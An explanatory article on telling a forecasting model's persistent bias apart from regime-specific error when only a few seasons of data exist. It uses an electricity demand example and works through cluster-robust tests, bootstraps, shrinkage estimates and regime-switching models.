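# Telling persistent model bias from regime-dependent noise in small deployment samples

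## What separates a persistent bias from noise that depends on the regime?

A regime is a period or setting, such as one season, market or group of users, in which the conditions that affect a model's errors stay roughly the same. A persistent bias is an average error in one direction that continues across regimes as long as the model is unchanged. Regime-dependent noise is an error that is shared by the observations within one regime and does not recur in a predictable direction in others. People who monitor a model after its release often have data from only one or two regimes, so a biased model can make the same errors as an unbiased model in an unusual regime.

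Suppose a grid company starts using a new model in November to predict each day's electricity demand from the temperature and the calendar. By the end of March it has about 150 daily forecasts, which average 5% above actual demand, with overprediction in every month. The company has no summer data yet, and it wants to know whether the model is flawed.

In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of French national electricity demand to temperature and calendar data from 2014 to 2017, then compared its predictions with later consumption. Demand averaged 10.6% below the predictions from October 2022 to the end of February 2023, a time of high prices and government appeals to save energy. It had also dropped well below them in spring 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown.

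### The error model

Take each day's error as the forecast minus the actual demand, in percent, so that a positive number means overprediction. The error has three parts:

error = b + r(regime) + e

The persistent bias, b, is the same every day of the year. It might arise because the training data included one region's demand twice. The regime effect, r, is the same every day within a regime but can change when the regime changes. An energy-saving campaign that lasts all winter would produce one. The sampling noise, e, varies from day to day within a regime, for example because of an unplanned factory shutdown. It averages out as days accumulate.

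Over 150 days most of e cancels, so the company's 5% is nearly all b + r. The record determines that sum but not how much of it is b and how much is r. A b of 5 with an r of 0 fits the winter as well as a b of 0 with an r of 5, or a b of 12 with an r of −7. The statistician Noel Cressie describes the same difficulty with maps in *A few statistical principles for data science* (2021). A single run of a strongly correlated random process can look like a fixed trend, and a second, independent set of data that showed the same pattern would suggest the trend is real. For the grid company, that second set has to come from another regime.

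Regimes can also differ in the size of e, which is separate from bias. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) compares forecasting models on household data. A scaled measure of the leading forecast's error was 0.41 in August and between 0.79 and 0.91 from December to March. These figures show that winter demand is harder to predict, but not whether the forecasts ran high or low, because the measure doesn't include the error's direction.

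### Three explanations of one winter

An effect shared by every day of one winter may not return the next, so the 5% has three possible explanations. The first is a persistent bias, where b is about 5 in every season. The second is a conditional bias, where a stable flaw in the model appears each winter. For example, the model may assume more electric heating than households now use, which would not matter in July. The third is a one-off regime effect, where something about this winter lowered demand and the model is sound.

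| Explanation | Next summer | Next winter |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent bias | Overprediction of about 5% | Overprediction of about 5% |
| Conditional bias in winter | Little or no overprediction, or a different error | Overprediction of about 5% |
| One-off regime effect | No reason to expect overprediction | No reason to expect overprediction |

A summer without overprediction would count against a persistent bias, but the company would have to wait for another winter to tell a conditional bias from a one-off effect. Even then the answer may be unclear, because each new season has its own shared effect, and how much a few seasons can show has to be calculated separately. More than one explanation can also be true. For example, a model may predict 2% too high all year, with an unusual winter adding to the error.

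On this account, the overprediction is a flaw because it would return if the company left the model alone, even though the cause may lie in the world rather than the model. The French shortfalls in electricity demand in 2020 and 2022 both came from changes in how people behaved, and a model that used only the weather and the calendar would have overpredicted in both. Doumèche and colleagues put the first shortfall at about a month and the second at more than six months, and the second outlasted their study. The French grid operator, RTE (2026), found that consumption in 2025, adjusted for weather and calendar, was about 6% below its 2014–2019 level for the third year running. Demand had recovered after the pandemic, but RTE reports no comparable recovery since the energy crisis. A model still tuned to 2014–2017 would therefore have overpredicted temporarily in 2020 and persistently from 2022.

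Forecasters could not tell from the data at the time which changes would last. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, an entry in a 2021 forecasting competition, notes that it was not obvious which lockdown habits, such as remote work and getting up later, would persist for months or years.

Even a large dataset may contain only one instance of a regime. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather models, scored its models on 2020, when there was a long heat wave over Siberia. All the models tended to run too cold there, but the millions of grid-point comparisons covered only one such summer. *WeatherBench 2* warns that one year is a small sample for bias statistics and advises against reading much into regional biases without their context.

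### Random and systematic error

Cressie gives working definitions that explain why more data from the same winter help so little. An error is random if the average of n such errors has a variability that shrinks to zero like 1/n. It is systematic if the variability of the average does not shrink to zero however large n becomes. In Cressie's model of systematic error, each observation carries a shared part with variance σ₀² and an independent part with variance σ². (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their mean.) The average of n observations then has variance

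σ₀² + σ²/n

Only the second term falls as observations accumulate within a winter. Suppose that average errors vary between winters with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and daily errors vary within a winter with a standard deviation of 8. The average error over 15 days of one winter then has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Over 150 days the standard deviation is 4.05, and it would still be about 4 if a winter could last 1,500 days.

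Whether r counts as random or systematic depends on what one averages over. A one-off effect is systematic within a single winter, since it is the same every day, but random over many winters, because each winter has a new value and the high values offset the low ones. A conditional bias remains after averaging over winters, and b remains after averaging over everything. Cressie says the most difficult part of the work in practice is knowing which errors are of which type.

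The remedy depends on the type of error. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) recommends repeated measurement for random errors, whereas systematic errors have to be identified and corrected. For the grid company, repeated measurement means collecting data from more winters, and more days from this winter would be a poor substitute.

### Biases that cancel

An overall average error of zero does not show that a model is unbiased either. If the grid company's model overpredicts by 5% on 180 winter days and underpredicts by 5% on 180 summer days, its average error over the 360 days is zero, even though the direction of its error is predictable every day. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes the same pattern in supermarket forecasts, which run too high for fast-selling goods and too low for slow-selling ones.

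The European Central Bank's inflation projections from 1999 to 2023 show no bias on average. In *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections*, Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2024) grouped the projections by the inflation rate known when each was made. When that rate was above about 1.8%, the bank tended to predict too little inflation for the following one to four quarters. Their shorter note, *The bias of the ECB's inflation projections*, puts this underprediction at up to 0.37 percentage points and reports slight overprediction when inflation was below the threshold. The economists excluded the largest misses, including those of the financial crisis and the pandemic, so a few extraordinary quarters do not explain the result.

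In financial markets, a forecaster's average bias can hide a much larger bias under particular conditions. Chagas, Bento and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting*, sorted market conditions into calm, intermediate and stressed, and checked forecasts of volatility, the size of price swings, in each. One neural-network forecaster, PatchTST, had an average bias of zero to three decimal places, but in calm markets it overpredicted by 0.014, well over a third of its typical error of 0.036. It remains unclear whether this is a true conditional bias, because the test data covered less than nine months. Such a short record can't distinguish an error that occurs in calm markets generally from one specific to the calm weeks of a particular year.

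How an evaluator groups forecasts matters as much as whether they group them at all. Tichy shows that grouping by outcome makes even a perfect forecast look biased. For goods that sold nothing on a given day, the forecasts were all above zero, because nobody predicts negative sales, so they were all too high. For goods with high sales, the bias appears to run the other way. *Beyond the record* (2026), on weather extremes, likewise shows that selecting the record heat and cold that occurred can make an ideal forecast seem not extreme enough.

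Grouping errors by something known in advance, such as the forecast itself, avoids this problem. The grid company can split its errors by month or by predicted temperature. If it instead selects days when demand turned out low, it will find overprediction even if the model has no flaw. Similarly, in the ECB study, Granziera and colleagues grouped errors by inflation at the time of forecasting, and the apparent bias grew when they regrouped them by the inflation that later occurred.

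### What a statistical test can report

A test begins with a baseline, the error expected if nothing is wrong. For the grid company, this could be zero, or the 1% by which the model overpredicted in trials before release. Doumèche and colleagues used data from 2018 and 2019 to measure how far demand normally differed from the model's predictions, then set a band of two standard deviations on either side. A 15-day average of the gap left that band only during the lockdowns and in the winter of 2022–2023. Such a departure is a signal, a deviation large enough to justify investigation, but it does not by itself establish a flaw in the model.

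The null hypothesis is the claim that a test is designed to challenge, usually that the true average error equals the baseline. The standard error measures how much an average would vary if one could collect the data again. With a daily standard deviation of 8 points and 150 independent days, it is 8 divided by the square root of 150, or about 0.65 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the average. Over many repetitions, intervals calculated this way would contain the true value 95% of the time. The grid company's interval is 3.7% to 6.3%, which excludes zero, so the company would reject the null hypothesis.

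The interval treats r as fixed, so it describes only b + r for this winter, which is narrower than what the company asked about. The usual test is meant to raise a false alarm in 5% of cases where the model lacks the flaw being tested for. But if the model is sound, winters differ by the 4 points assumed earlier, and the errors follow a bell curve, a test that ignores r will falsely signal persistent bias in about three winters out of four.

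Power is the probability that a test detects a flaw of a given size, and noise lowers it. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) notes that random error makes research more expensive and real effects harder to detect. The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts are an example of low power. In *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, Seong and Lee (2025) tested the null hypothesis of zero average error and could not reject it at any horizon. At three quarters ahead they had 25 forecasts, which averaged 0.30 percentage points too high with a standard error of 0.47. The test would have missed a true bias of 0.9 points, which is large relative to an inflation target of 2 or 3%, about half the time, so its result is only weak evidence that the forecasts were unbiased.

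Seong and Lee then split the forecasts by whether inflation was above or below the target when the bank made them. At one and three quarters ahead, the bank predicted too much inflation when it started below the target and too little when it started above. The split revealed errors that had cancelled out when the forecasts were pooled, but it left just 10 forecasts in the above-target group at three quarters. The underpredictions that Seong and Lee single out come from a single surge of inflation in 2021 and 2022. The European result is better evidence that this kind of bias recurs, because it covers a longer record and excludes the crisis quarters.

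### The cost of each mistake

The grid company can make a mistake by correcting a sound model or by leaving a flawed one in use. If it lowers every forecast by 5% and the winter was a one-off, the model will underpredict by about 5% on average in ordinary seasons, so the correction will have created a persistent bias. If the model has a conditional bias, the same correction will improve the winter forecasts but make the summer ones worse. If the bias is persistent and the company doesn't correct it, the company will keep arranging for 5% more electricity than it needs.

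A forecaster can mistake a temporary change for a lasting one, or a lasting change for a temporary one, and French electricity demand provides an example of each risk. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) treats the lockdown drop as a "non-persistent structural break". French demand was 5.6 gigawatts lower during lockdowns and returned to its earlier range outside them. Permanently lowering forecasts by that amount in spring 2020 would have left them far too low once people went back to work. Demand fell again in the winter of 2022, and a forecaster who expected it to recover as it had after the lockdowns would have overpredicted for years.

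Continually adjusting a model to recent data shortens the time either kind of error lasts, but it doesn't identify which kind is present. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), every model overpredicted when the lockdown began. Most of the adaptive models soon reduced their bias, while the ordinary model kept overpredicting.

With a fixed amount of data, a stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more real flaws, so the threshold should depend on how much harm each error does. The two are seldom equally harmful. Chagas and colleagues penalize underpredicting volatility more than overpredicting it, because a trader who underestimates risk in a stressed market can lose far more than one who is too cautious. A grid company has to match supply to demand at every moment, and electricity is expensive to store. If a shortage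 costs the company more than a surplus, it should require stronger evidence to lower its demand forecasts than to raise them.

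## How much can a small sample from a few regimes show?

When a record covers several regimes, their effects, r, partly cancel, so the average error becomes a better estimate of the persistent bias, b. The improvement depends on the number of regimes as well as the number of observations.

### The variance of the mean error

Suppose a record covers K regimes equally and has n observations in all, so each regime supplies n/K. The regime effects are independent of each other and have variance σ₀², and the noise has variance σ², as before. With n/K observations in place of n, the variance of one regime's average error is

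σ₀² + σ²/(n/K) = σ₀² + Kσ²/n

The overall mean error is the average of K of these regime averages. Averaging K independent quantities with the same variance divides that variance by K, which gives

σ₀²/K + σ²/n

More data from one regime shrink only the second term, because K stays the same. Data from new regimes shrink both.

Suppose the grid company's regime effects vary between seasons with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, single forecasts have noise of 10 points, and 400 forecasts from one season are 2 points too high on average. A calculation that ignores r gives a standard error of 10/√400, or 0.5 points, which puts the average four standard errors from zero and greatly overstates the evidence of bias. Including r raises the standard error to √(4 + 0.25), or 2.06 points. A model with no persistent bias would have an average error of at least 2 points, in either direction,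 in about a third of seasons.

| Record | Naive standard error | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 forecasts in one season | 1.0 | 2.24 |
| 400 forecasts in one season | 0.5 | 2.06 |
| 10,000 forecasts in one season | 0.1 | 2.00 |
| 100 forecasts in each of four seasons | 0.5 | 1.12 |

Spreading the same 400 forecasts over four seasons nearly halves the standard error, to about 1.12 points. Even then, the 2-point average is 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

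Collecting more data from one season makes the naive test worse. When the model is sound, the test gives a false alarm in about 63% of seasons with 400 forecasts and about 92% with 10,000. Econometricians call this problem clustering. A cluster is a group of observations whose errors may be correlated, such as the residents of one state or the forecasts of one season. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that ignoring clusters can cause enormous mistakes when the clusters are large.

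The formula also assumes that the K regimes are independent. French electricity demand stayed low for years after the energy crisis, so a model's average errors in three of those years would be closer to one draw of r than to three. Data from many places can have the same weakness. If the grid company runs its model in twelve districts during one winter of high prices, all twelve share the effect of the prices. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two-way clustering, which allows for correlation by both place and period, but data from one winter still cover only one period.

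### How many seasons a test needs

A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the average error is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true bias must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 in all. With unlimited data in every season, the noise term vanishes and the standard error is 2/√K, so a 2-point bias equals √K standard errors. The company needs about eight seasons for √K to reach 2.8, since 2.8 squared is 7.84.

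This calculation assumes the company knows σ₀, which measures how much seasons differ. If it has to estimate σ₀ from the same few seasons, it needs a higher threshold to allow for the error in that estimate. The next table gives the power to detect a 2-point bias, assuming unlimited data in each season and normally distributed regime effects.

| Seasons | Power if σ₀ is known | Power if σ₀ must be estimated |
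|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 9% |
| 4 | 52% | 29% |
| 8 | 81% | 68% |
| 10 | 89% | 80% |

With only 100 forecasts per season, the number of seasons needed rises from eight to ten if the company knows σ₀, and from ten to twelve if it doesn't. Larger biases take far fewer seasons to detect. With 80% power, detecting a 4-point bias takes two seasons if the company knows σ₀ and five if it must estimate it.

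The time needed depends on the kind of flaw. Eight three-month seasons take two years, but if the company suspects a flaw that appears only in winter, and winters differ from each other by the same 2 points, it needs eight winters, or about eight years. Few companies keep a model unchanged for that long.

### Why one season cannot reveal the regime variance

A single season provides one value of b + r. The scatter of the forecasts around their average can be used to estimate σ², but not σ₀, because r is the same for every forecast in the season. A 2-point average would be strong evidence of bias if σ₀ were zero and almost no evidence if σ₀ were 5 points, yet the scatter would be the same in both cases. The company needs information from outside that season to tell which value is right.

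Two seasons are barely better than one. If their averages give an estimated standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.9 to 64 points. With four seasons and the same estimate, the interval is 1.1 to 7.5 points.

The outside information could come from an older model's record, or from running the new model on past years' data that it didn't see in training. Similarly, Cressie notes that scientists usually have to measure an instrument's error outside the experiment, by repeated readings, before they can tell how much of the scatter in their data comes from the instrument. They then subtract the instrument's variance from the total. The company can do the same with its forecast noise once it has several seasons. If its season averages have a variance of 5, and noise in 100 forecasts accounts for 1 of that, the estimate of σ₀² is 4.

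Economists face the one-season problem when they study a policy that only one state has adopted. Lau and Li (2025), in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, point out that researchers have only one estimate from that state, so its uncertainty is hard to quantify. They solve this by comparing the state with unaffected ones and assuming a limit on how much more variable it could be.

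For the grid company, the affected cluster would be the new model's first season, and the comparison clusters could be six earlier seasons under the old model. The test statistic is the new season's average error minus the mean of the six earlier averages, divided by the standard deviation of those six. Suppose the new season's standard deviation is at most c times that of any earlier one. With m earlier seasons, the threshold at most conventional test levels is

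√(c² + 1/m) × t

where t is the usual threshold from the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. (The t distribution resembles the bell curve but has heavier tails, which allow for a standard deviation estimated from few values.) With six earlier seasons and c = 1, the threshold is 2.8. If the earlier averages had a standard deviation of 2 points, the new season would have to differ from them by about 5.6 points to give a signal. With c = 2 it would have to differ by 10.5 points.

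The data can't determine c, so Lau and Li suggest reporting the largest c at which the test still gives a signal. If the new model's first season were 8 points above the old average, the largest c would be 1.5. To blame the season, a critic would then have to argue that the new model's errors vary between seasons more than 1.5 times as much as the old model's did. The method works with as few as two comparison seasons, but the threshold at c = 1 is then about 15.6 standard deviations, so the test would miss almost any realistic flaw. The method also measures the new model's bias relative to the old one's, so it would not detect a bias that both models share.

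### Effective sample size

The effective sample size of a set of correlated observations is the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean equally precisely. Cressie defines it as the variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the mean. In an example he cites from satellite measurement, 2,961 observations taken over a short period had an effective sample size of only 202.3.

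When observations fall into regimes, any two from the same regime share r. Their correlation is

ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²)

which is 4/104, or about 0.04, for the grid company. With m observations in each regime, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

MacKinnon and colleagues call the denominator the Moulton factor. It is the ratio of the true variance of the mean to the variance calculated as if the forecasts were independent. For 400 forecasts in one season, the factor is 16.3, so they are equivalent to about 24 independent forecasts. For 100 forecasts in each of four seasons, it is 4.8, so they are equivalent to 83. Even a small correlation of about 0.04 limits a season to the equivalent of 1/ρ, or 26, independent forecasts, however long it lasts.

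Errors can also be correlated because each one carries over into the next. In a first-order autocorrelated series, each error equals a times the previous error plus fresh noise. Errors one day apart have a correlation of a, those two days apart a², and so on. Adding these correlations over a long series multiplies the variance of the mean by (1 + a)/(1 − a), so the effective sample size is approximately

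n(1 − a)/(1 + a)

If a is 0.5, then 150 daily errors give about as much information as 50 independent ones. With noise of 10 points, the standard error rises from 0.8 to 1.4 points.

The time between a forecast and its outcome affects this kind of correlation. Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, considers forecasters who know every earlier outcome when they issue the next forecast. If their forecasts are reliable by his definition, they have already used that information, so their errors are uncorrelated from day to day. A forecaster predicting a week ahead issues several more forecasts before learning that the first was wrong, and those forecasts can all err in the same direction. Bröcker expects tests of such forecasts to need further assumptions about the correlation.

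More days from the same season help when errors are autocorrelated, because the correlation fades as the days get further apart. At a = 0.5, 1,500 days give about as much information as 500 independent days. A regime effect does not fade while the regime lasts, so an analyst who corrects only for day-to-day correlation will still be overconfident about b.

### Averaging by regime

The simplest way to account for regimes is to reduce each one to its average error. Suppose the grid company has equal amounts of data from four seasons, with average errors of 4.1, −0.3, 2.9 and 1.3 points. Their mean is 2.0 and their standard deviation is 1.9, so the standard error is 1.9/√4, or about 0.96. The mean is 2.1 standard errors from zero, below the 5% threshold of 3.18 for a t distribution with K − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, so the company does not detect a bias. Its 95% confidence interval runs from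 −1.0 to 5.0. If it had used the bell-curve threshold of 1.96, it would have declared a bias.

Ibragimov and Müller, in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, give a general justification for this method. The method needs group averages that are independent, roughly bell-shaped and centered on the same true value. The averages need not be equally precise, because a theorem by Bakirov and Székely shows that unequal variances cannot raise the false-alarm rate of a 5% test above 5%. Financial economists had used the method since Fama and MacBeth (1973), estimating a relationship separately for each year and then running a t test on the yearly estimates.

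The choice of groups matters more than the arithmetic. The company could divide one winter into five months and run a t test with four degrees of freedom, but all five averages would contain the same r, and the test would count r as part of b. Overprediction in every month of one winter therefore adds little to the case for a persistent bias. Larger groups are more likely to be independent, but having fewer of them reduces power. Ibragimov and Müller calculate that with 16 equal groups, the test loses at most 5.8 percentage points of power compared with knowing the variance. The loss is much larger with only a few groups.

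MacKinnon and colleagues object to part of the test's justification. The argument that group averages follow a bell curve relies on averaging many weakly related observations within each group, and a shared effect such as r violates that condition. As a season's data grows, its average approaches b + r, so the distribution of season averages takes the shape of r's distribution. The test is still sound if r follows a bell curve or one of many symmetric distributions with heavier tails, but the company cannot check this with four values of r.

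Small samples can be especially misleading when some regimes are rare and extreme. Mueller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, warns that even moderately heavy tails can make the t test perform poorly when there are few clusters, and that clusters of very different sizes cause a similar problem. The French lockdowns and energy crisis both lowered demand, so a forecaster's extreme errors may be mostly in one direction. A short record without a crisis would then understate both the average error and the spread of the errors.

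The method can also miss real differences. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) reports simulations of the t test that compares two sets of clusters. When the clusters differed in variance, the test rejected true null hypotheses as rarely as 0.018% of the time, far below the intended 5%. It detected one moderate true difference in 7.21% of simulations, while a test that rearranged the clusters between the two sets detected it in 50.32%. The gap disappeared for large differences, and the rearrangement test was not better in every case.

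### Resampling whole regimes

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by creating many artificial datasets from the real one. If the company resampled individual days, it would break up the errors that days in the same season share, and it would get the naive standard error again. Block resampling keeps each season intact. The company draws four seasons at random with replacement, so one season may appear twice and another not at all. It then calculates the mean and repeats this thousands of times.

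With few regimes, this procedure understates the uncertainty. The spread of the resampled means is √((K − 1)/K) times the ordinary standard error, which is 0.87 times for four seasons and 0.71 times for two. In the four-season example, the resampled standard error is 0.83, and a bell-curve interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6. It excludes zero, although the t interval from the same four averages included it. With one season, every resample contains the same season, so the apparent uncertainty is zero.

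Ibragimov and Müller note that the theory behind block resampling relies on having a very large number of nearly uncorrelated blocks. Unequal block sizes are also a problem, because a resample may include the largest block several times or leave it out. In simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues cite, resampling by cluster sometimes gave far too many false alarms and sometimes far too few. They advise plotting the resampled estimates, because two peaks often mean that one or two clusters differ greatly from the rest.

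### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed in 2008, keeps every regime in every artificial dataset and changes only the signs of the errors. To test whether b is zero, the company assumes that it is, so the observed errors consist only of r and e. The company then tosses a coin for each season and, on tails, reverses the signs of all that season's errors. It recalculates the t statistic and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these artificial datasets whose t statistic is at least as far from zero as the real one. If regime effects are equally likely to be positive or negative, a dataset with reversed signs is as plausible as the original.

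Four seasons allow only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of signs, so the company can list them all. In the example, four patterns give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one: the original, the version with the −0.3 reversed, and each of these with every sign flipped. The p-value is therefore 4/16, or 0.25. Even if all four averages had the same sign, the p-value could not fall below 2/16, or 0.125. The company needs at least six seasons before this test can give a significant result at the 5% level.

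Matthew Webb proposed replacing the two signs with six possible multipliers, which allow 1,296 patterns for four seasons. MacKinnon and colleagues report that this sometimes works much better when there are very few clusters. The extra patterns make the p-value less coarse, but the evidence still comes from four seasons.

The method's reliability with few clusters depends on how similar the clusters are. *Randomization Inference* (2024) identifies only one theoretical analysis for a small, fixed number of clusters, by Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2021). They show that the false-alarm rate stays at or below its stated level, but apparently only if the explanatory variables are distributed similarly across clusters. A plain average error has no explanatory variables, but if the company also adjusts for temperature, winter and summer violate this condition because their temperatures are distributed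 differently.

A comparison between one season of a new model and several seasons of an old one can raise a false alarm or miss a real effect. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, when only one cluster has received the change, the standard error from the most common cluster-robust formula can be too small by a factor of five or more, which leads to frequent false alarms. The wild cluster bootstrap usually errs the other way, and with a single changed cluster it may almost never detect a real effect.

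Very unequal regimes also cause failures, because the largest one dominates the average. If half the company's forecasts come from one winter and the rest are split equally among five other seasons, the regime term in the variance is as large as it would be with 3.3 equal seasons. In a simulation described by MacKinnon and colleagues, one of 201 clusters held half of all observations, and the common cluster-robust t test raised false alarms nearly 50% of the time. The jackknife partly fixes this. It measures uncertainty by leaving out one cluster at a time and seeing how much the estimate changes. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested it on 50 clusters sized in proportion to the number of companies incorporated in each US state, with about half the total in Delaware. Jackknife-based methods were very robust to these differences in size.

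Extreme regimes can make the wild cluster bootstrap unreliable no matter how many clusters there are. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves this for the standard version when extreme values are so common that the variance is infinite.

MacKinnon and colleagues conclude that no particular number of clusters is always enough. The usual t test can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters when conditions are favorable, but unreliable with 200 when they aren't. They recommend running several methods and treating large differences between their results as a warning. They also describe a placebo check, in which researchers test for the effects of changes that never happened and count how often they find one. The grid company could take past seasons in which it kept the same model, pretend it had introduced a new one, and run its planned test on each. If a 5% test finds a change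 in far more than 5% of these cases, the company has underestimated how much seasons differ.

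## How can a stable bias be estimated apart from the regime?

To decide how much to correct its forecasts, the grid company needs an estimate of b, not just a test of whether b is zero. After only a few seasons, much of the average error may still come from r. A hierarchical model separates b and r by combining the errors with outside knowledge of how large persistent biases and regime effects tend to be.

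### A hierarchical model

The model has three levels. Individual errors vary around their season's average with variance σ², and the season averages vary around the bias b with variance σ₀². The prior distribution for b represents how large the company expected the bias to be before seeing the data. Here the prior is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of τ.

The four seasons in the earlier example had average errors of 4.1, −0.3, 2.9 and 1.3 points. Suppose each average comes from 100 forecasts with noise of 10 points. The variance of the averages is 3.7, and noise accounts for 1 of that, which leaves 2.7 as an estimate of σ₀². This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only four seasons, so suppose the company instead uses 4, the value from the old model's record.

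The company then estimates the common bias by averaging the seasons, with each season weighted by

1/(σ₀² + σ²/nₖ)

where nₖ is the number of forecasts in season k. A season with 400 forecasts gets only 18% more weight than one with 100, so a long season can't dominate the result. Here the seasons are equally long, so the weighted average is the plain average, 2.0 points, and its squared standard error is 5/4, or 1.25.

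The last step is shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward its prior value, more strongly when the data are weak. If V is the squared standard error, the estimate of b is

average error × τ²/(τ² + V)

Suppose τ is 1 point, so the company thought there was about a two-in-three chance that the bias was within 1 point of zero. After one season of 400 forecasts, V is 4.25, and a 2-point average error gives a bias estimate of 2/5.25, or about 0.38 points. With the same number of forecasts spread over four seasons, V is 1.25 and the estimate is 2/2.25, or about 0.89 points.

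The estimate still has a standard deviation of √(τ²V/(τ² + V)), which is 0.90 points after one season and 0.75 after four. The probability that b is positive rises from 50% before any data to 66% after one season and 88% after four. Even if the company knew b exactly, the next season's average error would still vary around it by about 2 points, because r changes from season to season.

In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, a survey of economic forecasting, Rossi (2021) reports that shrinkage is consistently among the best methods. This only indirectly supports shrinking a single bias, because the forecasters in the survey shrink the many coefficients inside a model. Rossi adds that the theory of many of these methods is still undeveloped for forecasting, especially when conditions change.

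### How much the prior matters

The next table shows how the estimate of b depends on τ, assuming that the average error stays at 2 points.

| Prior standard deviation (τ) | One season of 400 forecasts | Four seasons of 100 | Sixteen seasons of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.52 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.86 | 1.96 |

After one season, the largest estimate is about 14 times the smallest, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior. After sixteen seasons, the largest is about twice the smallest. The center of the prior also matters. If the model overpredicted by 1% in trials before release, the company could center the prior on 1 instead of 0. With τ at 1, the estimate would then be 1.19 points after one season and 1.44 after four.

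The assumed regime variance matters about as much as the prior. With τ at 1 and one season of data, the estimate is 0.89 points if seasons differ by 1 point and 0.12 if they differ by 4. The company can estimate τ from the long-run average errors of earlier models, and σ₀ from how much those models' errors differed between seasons. It should choose both values before looking at the new errors, then repeat the calculation with other plausible values. If those values lead to different decisions about whether to correct the model, the data are not enough to decide.

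### A check on direction

A simpler check uses only the sign of each season's average error. If the model has no persistent bias and r is equally likely to be positive or negative, each season is like a coin toss. The probability that five seasons all have the same sign is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. Five overpredictions in a row therefore just miss the usual 5% threshold, while six give a p-value of 0.031. If one season has the opposite sign, the company needs nine seasons to meet the threshold, because seven out of eight gives 0.070 and eight out of nine gives 0.039.

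The check ignores the size of the errors, so a single extreme season can't determine the result, but this also reduces its power. If the true bias is 2 points, the seasons differ by 2 points and each has 100 forecasts, all six seasons would agree in sign only about 29% of the time. The seasons must also be independent, so five months of one winter count as one observation.

Lopsided regime effects can make the check misleading. Suppose r is −1 point in nine seasons out of ten and +9 in the tenth, when there is a crisis. These effects average to zero, but a model without persistent bias would underpredict in all five seasons of a five-season sample 59% of the time.

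### Why a conditional bias needs a second visit

To allow for a conditional bias, the error model needs another term:

error = b + c(type) + r(visit) + e

Here c is the part of the error that recurs in every regime of a given type, such as winter, and r is the part specific to one occurrence, such as the winter of 2022–2023. Both are constant within a single winter, so we cannot separate them using data from that winter alone. A second winter has the same c but a new r, so the difference between the two winters gives a first indication of how much r varies.

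At least two visits are needed, and even two may not be enough. Suppose the model overpredicts by 5 points in one winter and 4 in the next. The mean is 4.5, and the standard error estimated from those two values is 0.5. The mean is therefore nine standard errors from zero, but the threshold for a t test with one degree of freedom is 12.7. If the old model's error varied between winters with a standard deviation of about 2 points, the company can use that figure instead. With plenty of data in each winter, the standard error is then 2/√2, or 1.4 points, and the mean is 3.2 standard errors from zero, above the normal distribution's threshold of 1.96.

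Even this result doesn't show that the bias is specific to winter, because a persistent bias would produce it too. The company has to compare winters with other seasons. If the model overpredicts by an average of 0.5 points across two summers, and summers vary as much as winters do, the difference is 4 points with a standard error of 2, which barely passes the threshold.

The visits must also be separate, meaning that whatever caused r has had a chance to change between them. Two winters in the same energy crisis may count as little more than one visit. When regimes return, old data can be more useful than recent data. Rossi makes a similar point about fitting models, noting that forecasters may benefit from giving more weight to distant observations if they come from the regime that helps most with the forecast.

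### Regimes that nobody observes directly

The calendar identifies the seasons, but other regimes are hidden. For example, the grid company may suspect that its customers switch between normal use and saving energy, but not know when. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, proposed a model for such cases and applied it to US economic output after the Second World War. In a simple version, the economy is either expanding or in recession, and each regime has its own average growth rate. The regimes follow a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of each regime next quarter depends only on the current regime. The analyst infers the regime from the growth figures.

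The same method works for forecast errors. Suppose the model's weekly errors average zero in normal weeks and 4 points in energy-saving weeks, with noise of 2 points in both. The chance that the next week is an energy-saving one is 5% after a normal week and 90% after an energy-saving week. The company starts with a 10% probability that customers were saving energy last week.

Before seeing this week's error, the company calculates a 13.5% probability (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) that customers are now saving energy. The error is 4 points, which is 7.4 times as likely in an energy-saving week as in a normal one. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by 7.4 and raises the probability to 54%. A second week with a 4-point error raises it to 88%.

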